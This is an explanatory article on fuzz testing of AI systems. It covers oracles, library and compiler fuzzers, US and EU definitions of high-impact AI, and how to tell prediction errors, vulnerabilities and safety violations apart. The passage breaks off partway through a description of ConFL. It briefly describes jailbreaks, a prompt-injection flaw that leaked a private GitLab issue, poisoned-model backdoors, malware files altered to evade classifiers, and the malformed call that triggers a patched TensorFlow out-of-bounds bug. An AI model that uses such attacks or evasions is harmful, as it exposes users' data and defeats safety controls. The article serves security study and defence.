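# Security vulnerabilities and safety violations found by fuzzing high-impact AI systems

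## What fuzzing is and how it is applied to AI systems

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, finds faults in software by automatically generating a very large number of inputs, running the software on them and checking for failures. It was first used on ordinary programs, and security testers still rely on it to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used it on AI systems, including trained models, the software that runs them, and complete products such as automated vehicles. In AI systems it mostly finds wrong predictions, and less often a flaw that an attacker could use or behaviour that breaks a safety rule.

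The word dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that sends a stream of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a 2019 survey by Manès, Han and colleagues, defines fuzzing more broadly as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the inputs it should expect. The inputs need not be chosen at random. The survey defines fuzz testing as the use of such runs to check whether the program breaks a stated policy. Early fuzzers checked only whether the program crashed, but the policy can be any rule that can be checked by observing a run. The method can therefore be applied to AI systems, where many failures leave the program running. Researchers who fuzz AI systems usually also expect a fuzzer to use what it observed in earlier runs to choose the next inputs. By this standard, an attack that solves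 a single optimisation problem against a single model, without such a loop, is not fuzzing.

### The fuzzing loop

To test a model that names the road sign in a photograph, a fuzzer starts from a seed, an ordinary valid input such as a photo of a stop sign that the model labels correctly. It applies a mutation, a small change such as a slight blur or a three-degree tilt, and runs the model on the changed photo. From this run, called the execution, the fuzzer records feedback, the information that steers the search. The Lamarr Institute's 2021 introduction, *Fuzzy testing for AI systems*, gives the example of neuron coverage, a measure of which units in the network the tests have strongly activated so far. The fuzzer also records whether the run failed according to the test oracle, the rule that separates failures from normal runs. Here the rule can be that the label must not change, because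 a slightly blurred stop sign is still a stop sign.

Suppose the blurred photo still gets the label "stop", but it strongly activates units that no earlier test had activated. This is not a failure, but the fuzzer adds the photo to the pool of seeds because it reached new behaviour. Some rounds later the fuzzer tilts and darkens the saved photo, and the model labels the result as a speed limit. This breaks the oracle's rule, so the fuzzer adds the image to the list of failures. The loop continues until the time runs out or a critical error stops it, and the fuzzer periodically discards the less interesting saved inputs.

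Manès and colleagues write the same procedure as a general algorithm. It takes a time limit and a set of configurations *C*. For a simple mutating fuzzer, one configuration is the program together with a seed and a mutation rate. It returns a set of bugs *B*, which starts out empty. Each turn of the loop does the following:

1. pick one configuration from *C*;
2. generate test cases from it;
3. run the program on them and apply the oracle, which yields new bugs *B′* and information about the runs;
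4. update *C* with that information, and replace *B* with *B* ∪ *B′*.

Some fuzzers skip the update. Radamsa, a fuzzer for ordinary software, never changes *C*, so nothing it meets in one run affects the next.

A fuzzer can learn more from a run if it can observe the program's internals. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, which for the road-sign model means the image, the label and perhaps a confidence score. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals. Typically it collects the conditions that made a run follow one path through the code, then uses them to solve for an input that follows another path. This is systematic, but usually much slower. A grey-box fuzzer collects partial information that is quick to gather, such as which parts of the code ran, and uses the time saved to test more inputs. AFL, one of the best-known fuzzers for ordinary software, works this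 way. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and Manès and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to classify fuzzers by their own judgement.

The road-sign fuzzer is a grey-box fuzzer that uses neuron coverage instead of code coverage. Code coverage is useful because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line of code that it never runs. The connection between a newly activated neuron and a fault is much less clear, and the Lamarr Institute notes that researchers disagree about whether neuron coverage is a suitable measure at all.

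### Why AI systems need different inputs and oracles

A traditional fuzzer can work well by flipping random bits in a file. If the file is a compressed photograph, however, the image decoder will often reject the altered version before it reaches the model. Fuzzers for AI therefore change meaningful features of the input, which differ by target. For image models, they usually add blur, noise or distortion. These filters produce many variations close to the original photo but none far from it. The Lamarr Institute gives the example that turning a picture of a dog into an orange would take a practically infinite number of filters. Adding or removing whole objects requires an image generator.

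Some targets take inputs other than images. The input to a machine-learning library is a call with tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a set shape and data type, and a call with the wrong shape usually fails at the first check. The input to a driving system is a scenario that unfolds over time, with a road, weather, other cars and pedestrians, and it should be physically possible. The input to a server that answers many users at once is a stream of requests whose order and timing can matter as much as their content. The tester has to decide how strictly to limit the generated inputs, because loose limits waste most of the runs on meaningless inputs, while strict ones exclude unusual but possible inputs and so miss some faults.

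Recognising a failure is harder still unless the system crashes, because an image the fuzzer has just generated has no recorded correct answer. Researchers have settled on four kinds of oracle for detecting failures, and many fuzzers combine them.

A *crash oracle* counts a run as a failure if the program crashes, hangs or stops with an unexpected error. DocTer generates calls to machine-learning libraries from the rules in their documentation and checks for these failures. A crash oracle can be used without knowing the correct output, but because it doesn't check the output, it misses faults that let the program finish normally with a wrong result.

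A *differential oracle* runs the same input through two implementations that should agree and counts a disagreement as a failure. NNSmith, a fuzzer for the compilers that prepare models to run on particular chips, generates small neural networks and compares each compiled network's results with those of a reference version. Two correct implementations can differ in the last decimal places, so the tester has to choose a tolerance carefully.

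A *specification-based oracle* checks the run against an explicit rule. DriveFuzz, which generates traffic scenarios for driving systems, checks in simulation for collisions and other violations of safe-driving rules. The findings depend on the rule, so if it ignores who caused a crash, the fuzzer will report crashes that no driver could have avoided.

An *inconsistency-based oracle* checks for unexpected changes between related runs, as in the road-sign example, without using a second implementation or a full rule about correct behaviour. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer for trained models, uses this kind of oracle. The check is unreliable when a mutation alters the input too much. If the mutation blurs the sign until a person could not read it either, a changed label no longer shows a fault in the model.

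According to the Lamarr Institute, generic oracles are mainly useful for detecting crashes and computational errors, while other oracles require knowledge of the application.

### The four layers

The road-sign model needs other software to run, and it is only one part of the car. Researchers have built fuzzers for each layer.

To test the trained model itself, the fuzzer gives it the kinds of input it would receive in use, such as images, sentences or sensor readings, and monitors its predictions.

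Machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, carry out a model's computations. They provide many operators, which are single computations such as a convolution, usually written in C++ or in code for graphics processors (GPUs). The fuzzer calls these operators with unusual arguments, such as an empty tensor, a negative size, or two shapes that don't fit together. In C++, a mistake about a size can make the program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, so a bug that looks minor can be useful to an attacker.

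A compiler such as TVM or XLA translates a model into fast code for a particular chip. A fuzzer gives the compiler whole models, or pieces of its intermediate code, and checks for crashes and compiled programs that compute something different from the original.

The last layer is the complete system. Driving systems such as Baidu Apollo and Autoware handle perception, planning and control for automated vehicles, and the fuzzer tests them with scenarios in a simulator. For an agent built on a language model, the fuzzer supplies prompts, conversations and tool requests. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, the servers that run a language model for many users at once, don't fit neatly into these layers because they are infrastructure, like a library, but testers fuzz them as running systems, with streams of requests.

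A fuzzer aimed at one layer can trigger a fault in another. If a compiled road-sign model gives the wrong label, the error may come from the model itself or from the compiler changing its arithmetic.

A flaw that an attacker could use may get an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of known software vulnerabilities. The entry has an identifier, a short description and references, so that everyone who has to fix the flaw can refer to the same one. An entry does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw. Many entries also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access or help the attacker needs, and how much an attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.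 The base score covers only technical severity, so a bug in a library gets the same score whether the library runs in a photo album or a hospital scanner.

### What counts as high-impact

The term "high-impact" refers to where the software is used. Researchers apply it loosely to AI in settings such as medical diagnosis, finance and driving. In this sense, an AI system is high-impact if its failure can seriously affect people's safety, health, rights, money or data. Two official definitions are much narrower.

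The American definition of high-impact AI applies to the federal government's own use of AI. *Memo 25-21* (2025), issued by the Executive Office of the President on 3 April 2025, covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on any of six areas, including health and safety, civil rights and privacy, critical infrastructure, and access to credit, housing or employment. Some uses count as high-impact unless an official documents otherwise, including moving vehicles or robots that could cause significant injury, and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document a set of minimum practices for high-impact uses or safely stop those uses. The practices include testing before deployment. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test by other means, such as querying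 the service and observing the outputs, which amounts to black-box testing.

Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends largely on the meaning of "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI output generally falls outside the definition if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* quotes a policy analyst who worries that a tool can heavily influence an outcome and still not count as high-impact. The 2025 memo's definition of risk also excludes the security and confidentiality of the data that people put into a model. If fuzzing finds a bug that exposes one user's text to another, the memo therefore doesn't count it as a risk from the use of AI.

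The European Union's AI Act uses the term "high-risk" and applies to companies as well as public bodies. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, unless it profiles people.

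The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and delayed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, in matters unrelated to safety, is no longer a safety component, but AI whose malfunction would endanger health and safety always is. Before the change, the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page gave the example of a lane assistant that is sold as a comfort feature but is a safety component because it could steer the car into a collision. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, so as of December 2026 they are not yet binding. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)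 counts only one of the expected standards as published.

The high-risk class has limited direct effect on vehicles. The AI Act puts them in a separate group of products, along with aviation, and only a handful of its articles apply directly to that group under the current wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Those articles do not include the detailed requirements for high-risk AI, which apply to cars only as far as lawmakers write them into vehicle law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, into the same group. A driverless taxi that a private company runs in Phoenix falls under neither the American definition nor the European one, although few people would deny that its failures matter.

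Libraries such as PyTorch fall outside both definitions for a different reason, because they have no use of their own that could be high-impact. The same PyTorch release can run a music recommender and a system that spots pedestrians. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them. The 2026 text exempts suppliers who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, and TensorFlow, PyTorch and vLLM all have such licences. Whoever builds a high-risk system on one of these libraries therefore has the duty to deal with its flaws. A memory error that a fuzzer finds in a library operator may affect many cars or hospitals, although the finding alone does not show a fault in any particular one.

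## How prediction errors, security vulnerabilities and safety violations are told apart

When a fuzzer makes a library operator write outside its own memory, a tester may record a crash, a security specialist may see a way to break into the machine, and a car maker may worry about the vehicles that run the library. All three can be right, because each is concerned with a different aspect of the same fault. Papers on fuzzing AI systems label faults inconsistently, so their results are hard to compare without fixed definitions.

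### Failure types in the fuzzing literature

A survey from August 2026 covers 125 studies that fuzz AI systems. Its reviewers sorted the failures in those studies into five main types:

- misclassification, which includes wrong predictions, changed labels, degraded outputs and unstable behaviour under altered inputs;
- crash or runtime error, which includes unexpected errors, failed internal checks and invalid states as well as outright crashes;
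- numerical inconsistency, where results differ between implementations, chips or optimisation levels that should agree;
- security vulnerability, meaning a security-relevant defect in a model, a library or one of its operators;
- safety violation, meaning behaviour that breaks a safety requirement of the task, the policy or the environment.

The reviewers also used some rarer labels, such as performance bugs, translation errors, and perception or steering failures in automated driving.

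A single study can fall into more than one of these categories. HirGen, a fuzzer for model compilers, found crashes and numerical inconsistencies. Tzer, another compiler fuzzer, found both of these and performance bugs. Tappler and colleagues tested reinforcement learning agents and reported poor task performance and safety violations.

The type of failure reported depends mostly on which layer is tested. Studies of trained models report misclassification, studies of libraries and compilers report crashes, inconsistencies and most of the vulnerabilities, and studies of complete systems report the safety violations. This is partly because testers can report only what they can observe. For example, fuzzing a road-sign classifier on its own can show that it misreads a stop sign, but not whether a car using it would fail to stop.

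The five types also describe different stages of a failure. The oracle can detect a crash or a numerical inconsistency during the run, but finding out whether somebody could exploit it, which would make it a vulnerability, usually takes further analysis after the fuzzer has stopped. The same failure can therefore be both a crash and a vulnerability, and if a paper reports only crashes, some of them may be vulnerabilities that nobody looked for.

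### Three definitions

Prediction errors, security vulnerabilities and safety violations are easier to tell apart when we ask which requirement the failure breaks, at which layer it appears, and whether it requires an adversary.

A prediction error is a wrong or unstable output from a trained model. It breaks a requirement about the output, for example that a slightly blurred stop sign should still be labeled "stop". Fog or a dirty lens can cause a prediction error as easily as an attacker can.

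A security vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone read, change or stop something without authorization. It can be in any layer of the system, and it is a vulnerability even if nobody ever exploits it. To establish that a flaw is a vulnerability, the tester has to work out who could supply the harmful input and what that person would gain. Fuzzing alone does not establish this, because a fuzzer can feed a component inputs that no outsider could send.

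A safety violation occurs when the whole system, in the real world or in simulation, breaks a stated safety requirement, for example by causing a collision. It counts as a violation whether or not anyone attacked the system. The requirement has to be stated before the run, since otherwise the tester could call any odd manoeuvre a violation afterwards.

| | Requirement it breaks | Where it shows | Does it take an adversary? |
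|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The output should be correct, or stable under small changes | Trained model | No |
| Security vulnerability | Nobody should read, change or stop something without the right to | Any layer | Yes, but a possible one is enough |
| Safety violation | The system should keep to a stated safety rule | Complete system | No |

A prediction error is a wrong output, a security vulnerability gives an attacker a capability, and a safety violation is a harmful outcome, so a single defect can lead to all three. Suppose a car accepts images from other vehicles, and an operator in its machine-learning library reserves too little memory for images of an unusual size. An attacker sends such an image, which overwrites part of the sign model's parameters. The model then labels a stop sign as a speed limit, and the car drives into the junction. The memory flaw was a vulnerability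 from the day the car went on sale, even before the attack, while the wrong label is a prediction error and the drive into the junction is a safety violation.

These categories also overlap in real cases. PlanFuzz, a fuzzer for driving systems, looks for roadside objects that an attacker could use to make a car stop unnecessarily, so its results concern both security and driving behaviour. If a language-model server mixes up data from two users' requests, one user gets a wrong answer and may also see the other's text.

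### Terms from security and safety engineering

Security specialists describe the damage from an attack in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which correspond to "read, change or stop" in the definition above. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their definition also covers conditions that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". This second part is wider and easier to dispute, because people can disagree about what a product's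 implicit policy is.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of weaknesses, which are types of mistakes, such as allocating resources without a limit (CWE-770). The weakness type describes the cause of a vulnerability, and the three security properties describe its effect. A crash message from fuzzing establishes neither on its own, because two crashes with the same message can come from different mistakes, and only one of the crashes may be useful to an attacker.

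CVE numbering authorities assign identifiers to vulnerabilities, and many of them make the affected products. They may not accept or refuse an entry solely because the product uses AI, but they should not treat behaviour without any security impact as a vulnerability. The rules give a gain in access for an attacker and a loss of availability as examples of impact. A wrong label is not among these examples, although an attacker could use one to achieve either effect.

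Safety engineers focus on the people who could get hurt, and distinguish "harm", meaning injury or damage, from a "hazard", a condition that can lead to it. A car that runs a stop sign creates a hazard, but harm follows only if somebody is in the way. Fuzzers for driving systems usually report both as safety violations, since one rule may forbid collisions and another running the sign.

Engineers also distinguish failures from faults. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) follows the standard definitions, in which a failure is an incident where the service delivered "deviates from the correct service" and a fault is its root cause. The survey divides an AI system into six layers, from the service users see down to the hardware, and counts a classifier's wrong inference as a failure of the service. It lists attacks among the causes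 of failure, along with bad data, programming mistakes and network trouble, so the same failure can happen with or without an attack.

A vulnerability is a fault that may go unexploited for years, while a prediction error or a safety violation is an event in a particular run. If a car's traffic-sign model fails, that failure is a fault in one part of the car, which the other parts may or may not correct. Counts of vulnerabilities and safety violations are therefore not directly comparable. One faulty line of code can cause thousands of violations in a simulator, and a tester who does not group them by cause will report a very large number for a single problem.

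### A misread sign and a crash without an outsider

If the sign model labels a stop sign as a speed limit, it has made a prediction error, even if the car still stops because its map shows a stop line at that junction. There is no safety violation if the car stops where it should, but if it brakes late and stops past the line, that is a violation even on an empty road, provided the tester's rules cover it.

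A tester who records only violations would discard the run in which the car stopped correctly and miss a useful warning. Yu and colleagues note that fault-tolerant design can keep a fault hidden for some time. In this run the fault was masked by the map, and the car might not stop at a junction missing from the map.

The error is harder to classify if somebody caused it by sticking tape on the sign. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives a similar example, in which changes too small to notice make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit. The company attributes the failure to the surrounding application, which did not detect or limit such inputs. It does not consider this a vulnerability of the model, because the model applies its parameters as trained.

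NVIDIA's argument is about the model and does not establish whether the car has a vulnerability. By the definition used here, it does if an outsider can reliably use the tape to control where the car stops. A single run in which the car stopped correctly does not rule this out, because the attacker might succeed at another junction. Such a flaw might not get a CVE entry, because the CVE Program advises against treating physical attacks as vulnerabilities unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against them. Its examples of physical attacks are theft, damage and access to hardware such as memory chips, and it is unclear whether tape on a public road sign falls in the same category.

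A library operator that crashes when it receives an empty tensor has a bug, but the bug has no security impact on a computer where only the owner can call the operator. The owner is already free to stop the program at any time, so the crash gives nobody a new capability. If the owner puts the same operator behind a website that accepts files from strangers, any visitor can stop the service, and the crash becomes a vulnerability although the code has not changed.

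The developers of a library cannot know about every such website, so their security policies have to state which callers and inputs they trust. Under the CVE rules, if the maker of a product decides that a vulnerability exists, other numbering authorities should agree. If an authority cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier. Two library makers could therefore follow the rules and still classify the same crash differently, so a comparison of their CVE totals would partly reflect their policies.

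A software crash in the owner's own system can be a safety violation even when no attacker is involved. If the operator is part of a car's perception software and a brief camera failure produces the empty tensor, the crash may leave the car unable to detect the road while it is moving.

Memory exhaustion is also hard to classify. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*, Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023) collected 627 real bugs from TensorFlow and PyTorch and sorted them into security vulnerabilities, logical bugs and performance bugs. They define a vulnerability as a flaw that outside attackers can exploit to take control of the software. This is much narrower than the CVE definition, which also includes reading data and stopping a service. Their example of a performance bug is a very large input that uses up all the memory, but on a shared server the same input could deny service to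 everyone else. The CVE Program would not normally count an attack that works only by brute force as a vulnerability, but it may count a missing defence against one, under CWE-770.

### An altered file that fools a malware classifier

Malware classifiers are built for security, so their prediction errors tend to look like vulnerabilities. *MalFuzz* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) fuzzed three models that label Windows programs as malicious or benign. MalConv and Convnet read a file's raw bytes, while CNN 2-d uses a small greyscale image made from the file. The team trained each model on 24,000 files, and the models correctly labelled 97%, 90% and 92% of separate test files.

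The fuzzer started from 500 malicious files that all three models detected. It changed only parts that a program does not need in order to run, and recorded an error when the model classified the altered file as benign. It measured coverage using the values in the model's first and last layers, and kept an altered file as a new seed when these values were far enough from all those seen before.

In 30 minutes the fuzzer produced 924 files that fooled MalConv, 829 that fooled Convnet and 2,624 that fooled CNN 2-d. An adapted version of TensorFuzz, an earlier fuzzer that altered files with random noise, produced 412, 44 and 328 for the same models. Many of these files must be variants of the same seeds, since there were only 500 seeds, so the number of files is not the number of separate defects in a model.

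The oracle relies on altered malware still being malware. To check this, Liu and colleagues took the files produced in the first ten minutes, ran them in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and compared their operating system requests with those of the originals. About 92.9% of the files from MalFuzz still behaved as before, against 8.56% of those from TensorFuzz. TensorFuzz's random noise had broken most of its files, and classifying a broken program as harmless is not clearly a mistake. Most of TensorFuzz's apparent errors may therefore not even be prediction errors.

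Liu and colleagues call what they found classification errors, and their remedy is to retrain the model on the files it misclassified. The term "errors" fits because they tested three models they trained themselves, outside any antivirus product, so nobody gained access to anything. The experiment is also from 2022, so its counts don't show how current products perform.

In a real product, a misclassified file could get past a defence. But the CVE Program advises against counting the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This is practical because no detector catches everything, and if every missed file got an entry, the register would fill with entries that nobody could fix one by one. If the same change let any malicious file pass, the technique might count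 as ineffective. The 2022 counts do not show that such a change exists, because the fuzzer could choose different changes for different files.

### Whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chatbot give help its developer trained it to refuse. Vendors and security writers disagree about how to classify jailbreaks, and part of the disagreement is about what a vulnerability register is for.

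OpenAI (2025) limits its CVE policy, published on 20 November 2025, to technical flaws that could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through separate channels. Yet it calls these excluded problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, so even an undisputed security flaw in a chatbot service may never appear in the CVE register.

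NVIDIA reaches the same conclusion by asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. The company argues that both answers are no in almost all cases, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the known families of attack, and an entry for each model would only repeat this. It makes one exception, for models with a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, because users can identify and replace the file containing the compromised weights.

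The second question concerns how useful an identifier would be. A flaw is still a flaw when every product has it, and the CVE rules cover widely shared problems. If a product's functionality or specification cannot be used securely at all, the authority must assign one identifier for it. This rule would be hard to apply to language models in general, which are not a single product or specification, but it weakens the argument that a vulnerability must be unique to one product.

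*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, takes the opposite view and describes jailbreaks as "the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation". It argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, they need a standard severity rating so that organisations can decide what to deal with first. This is compatible with much of NVIDIA's position, because one could rate the severity of jailbreaks without entering them in a register of discrete, fixable flaws.

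The main dispute is whether a developer's content rules are a security policy. If they are, a jailbreak fits the second part of the CVE definition, which covers violations of such a policy. It does not fit if they are only rules about the product's behaviour, because the user has received text without gaining access to anyone's data or machine. The answer could change, since the CVE Program's rules allow for new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, and require the programme to consider an update if a consensus develops around a borderline kind of issue.

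The classification is much clearer when a prompt exposes data. An entry in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page of a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a language model processes. This breaches confidentiality because the attacker has no right to read the issue. The catalogue of weaknesses also separates such flaws from jailbreaks. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the copy published by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes guidance for a weakness in how software builds its prompts, which warns that the root cause of a jailbreak might be a different weakness.

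According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, the programme's AI working group also stressed that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The group drafted a guide on when flaws in AI products should get an identifier. Decisions about which flaws get identifiers affect later research, because studies that count CVE entries miss jailbreaks that vendors keep out of the register. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), for example, used AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on AI itself.

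Under the definitions used here, a chatbot's help with a request is a safety violation if the developer has stated that the complete product must refuse that request, even if the user does nothing with the answer. It is a security vulnerability only if the same method lets someone read, change or stop something without authorization. "Prediction error" is a poor description because the answer may be accurate.

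### How reliable the survey's labels are

The August 2026 survey separates these categories less clearly. It describes a security vulnerability as a "security-relevant" defect, which is nearly circular and leaves out what an attacker could gain. One of its tables lists "safety or security violations" as a single example of a failure type. Perception and steering failures in driving have their own label, although many of them would also fit under misclassification or safety violation. Another of the rarer labels, "coverage deficiency", describes a shortcoming of the tests more than a failure of the system.

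In the MalFuzz study, Liu and colleagues tested models in isolation and reported classification errors. The survey, however, uses MalFuzz as an example of fuzzing complete systems and lists malware evasion among the failures that such testing can expose. A reader who relied on the survey alone could mistake the study for evidence about a working security product.

Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, first proposed labels for 208 candidate papers. A human annotator checked the proposals against the papers and corrected them, and a second person reviewed the result. The two people initially agreed on 144 of the 208 papers (69.2%), which shows how difficult the task was. They resolved every disagreement by going back to the papers.

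The 30.8% disagreement rate covers decisions about whether a paper belonged in the survey as well as how its failures were labelled, so it does not show how many failure labels were wrong. Of the 208 papers, 83 were left out of the final set. Many disagreements were about whether a study used fuzzing, or whether it fuzzed an AI system or used AI to fuzz ordinary software. Others were about the target, the technique or the oracle. The reviewers give no separate rate for failure types, so agreement on those could be higher or lower than 69.2%.

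The checker also saw the annotator's labels instead of labelling independently, which tends to inflate agreement. For the same reason, the reviewers did not calculate Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance agreement. They describe the 69.2% as an indication of how hard the labelling was, not as a formal measure of reliability.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues had similar difficulty with a simpler task. Three of them independently reviewed reports of individual bugs, noting the type of bug, the affected function and the software release. They initially disagreed on 27.3% of the PyTorch reports and 19.1% of the TensorFlow reports, but resolved nearly all of these disagreements through group discussion. They did not review 179 TensorFlow security records this way, because the TensorFlow community had already confirmed them as vulnerabilities. Their benchmark therefore combines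 their own judgement with that of TensorFlow's maintainers.

Uncertain labels affect the smallest categories most. Only a handful of the survey's studies have the vulnerability label, and even fewer have the safety label. Relabeling two or three papers would therefore change either share considerably, but misclassification would remain the largest category.

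## Vulnerabilities in machine-learning libraries

Stevens, Suciu and colleagues were already fuzzing machine-learning software for security flaws in 2017. In *Summoning Demons*, they argued that an attacker who exploits a bug in the software can do more than an attacker who only tricks a correct model into a wrong answer. They disclosed five vulnerabilities and obtained three new CVE identifiers, some of them for OpenCV, an image-processing library. Later researchers concentrated on the operators of TensorFlow and PyTorch.

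### Why operators can reach the wrong memory

Most people call these libraries from Python, which stops a program with an error if it tries to read the tenth item of a three-item list. The C++ and GPU code behind most operators runs much faster, but it normally doesn't check that an index is within range.

An operator receives a tensor as the address of a block of memory, with the tensor's shape and data type. It uses the shape to calculate where each number is. If another argument doesn't fit the shape, the calculated address can lie outside the block, and the operator then reads or overwrites whatever is there.

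Developers guard against this with hand-written checks for each operator. In TensorFlow they use a macro, `OP_REQUIRES`, which returns an error to Python if a condition is false. One missing check can expose memory. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ConFL*, found that TensorFlow's operators take five parameters on average, so developers have a lot to check. They concluded that library developers put performance and functionality ahead of security, and that checks for empty arrays in particular are often missing.

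TensorFlow's default "eager" mode, which runs each operator as soon as Python calls it, has less protection because it skips the functions that work out tensor shapes in advance, along with any checks inside them. TensorFlow's security policy rates the risk as low, since an attacker would need to control the model to exploit this, but advises against serving models in this mode.

Developers also write assertions, which TensorFlow's code calls `CHECK`s. A failed assertion stops the whole program instead of returning an error. This protects memory, but anyone who can make the assertion fail can shut the program down.

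### From a malformed argument to an out-of-bounds access

The operator `SparseBincount` counts how often each whole number appears in a sparse tensor, which stores only its filled cells. The argument `indices` gives the positions of these cells, `values` gives the numbers in them, and `size` sets the number of bins, or counters, in each row of the output.

Corgea's *Heap OOB in `SparseBinCount`* reproduces the advisory for a flaw in this operator, including a call that triggers it. The call supplies three positions (0, 1 and 2) but only two values (0 and −10,000,000), and specifies a single-cell output (one row and one bin).

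The operator goes through the positions in a loop. Each time, it takes a row number from `indices` and a bin number from `values`, then updates that bin. TensorFlow lays out the output row by row, so the location of a bin, counted in cells from the start of the output, is *row* × *size* + *bin*. The call then has the following effect:

1. For the first position, the row is 0 and the bin is 0. The location is 0 × 1 + 0 = 0, which is the only cell, so nothing goes wrong.
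2. For the second position, the row is 1 and the bin is −10,000,000. The location is 1 × 1 − 10,000,000 = −9,999,999. If each cell takes four bytes, this is about 40 megabytes before the start of the output.
3. For the third position, there is no third value, so the operator would also read past the end of `values`.

The program will probably crash at the second step, because it is unlikely to own memory that far away. A negative number closer to zero could point to memory it does own, and the operator would then change other data without any error message. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-41226 Detail*, this happens because TensorFlow does not check the elements of `values` against the shape of the output. The developers fixed this in TensorFlow 2.7.0 and in the older releases they still supported.

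The public records differ on how serious the flaw is. GCVE's *GHSA-374m-jm66-3vj8* (2021) rates it "moderate" and classifies it as an out-of-bounds read. OSV's *CVE-2021-41226* (2021) gives it a high CVSS score of 7.1, with serious effects on confidentiality and availability but none on integrity. However, the loop in the advisory writes to the calculated location, which can damage integrity. The score is also based on an attacker who already has local access to the machine. The later dispute about these flaws is mainly about whether an outsider could ever supply such a call.

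### Where fuzzers get their rules

A library fuzzer needs rules, or constraints, that describe valid arguments in order to get past the first checks and reach code like the loop in `SparseBincount`. These fuzzers differ mainly in where their rules come from.

| Fuzzer | Source of its rules |
|---|---|
| DocTer | The library's documentation |
| FreeFuzz | Recorded calls from open-source programs and models |
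| DeepRel | FreeFuzz's recorded calls, reused for similar functions |
| IvySyn | Data types in the C++ code, and the developers' own tests |
| SkipFuzz | Its own runs, by learning which inputs the library accepts |
| Orion | The causes of past vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch |
| ConFL | The checks in the library's source code |
| GPU-Fuzz | Documentation that its developers turned into formulas by hand |

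Each source has drawbacks. Documentation can be outdated or missing, and according to Liu and colleagues, only 33% of DocTer's inputs are valid. FreeFuzz can record calls only to functions that somebody already uses. SkipFuzz needs neither documentation nor examples, but it spends part of its running time learning the rules. Orion's approach is efficient if developers repeat their mistakes, but less useful for new kinds of mistakes.

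### How ConFL works

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, first tried to write tests by hand, without success. One of their targets was `BoostedTreesCalculateBestFeatureSplit`, an operator that finds the best way to divide data at a node of a decision tree. They supplied statistics with one number per entry and set the parameter `logits_dimension` to 2. TensorFlow rejected the call because the "hessian dim" was −1. No parameter has that name, and the error message stated the condition backwards. A tester could learn from the source code, but not from the message, that the operator had subtracted `logits_dimension` from the number of statistics per entry, 1 − 2, and needed a positive result.

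ConFL automates this kind of reading. It first searches TensorFlow's Python modules for operators, and it found 9,689. It then drops those that never call C++ code and merges those that have the same parameters and lead to the same C++ functions. For the main experiments, the team took a module of 1,355 low-level operators and removed 24 that were obsolete or pointless to test and 65 that needed Google's TPU chips, which left 1,266.

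The next step is to extract four kinds of constraint:

- Environmental constraints concern how and where an operator runs, for example in eager mode or on a GPU. There were 6.
- Dependency constraints concern what must exist beforehand. One operator needs a saved model file, and another can take an item off a stack only after a third has put one there. There were 23.
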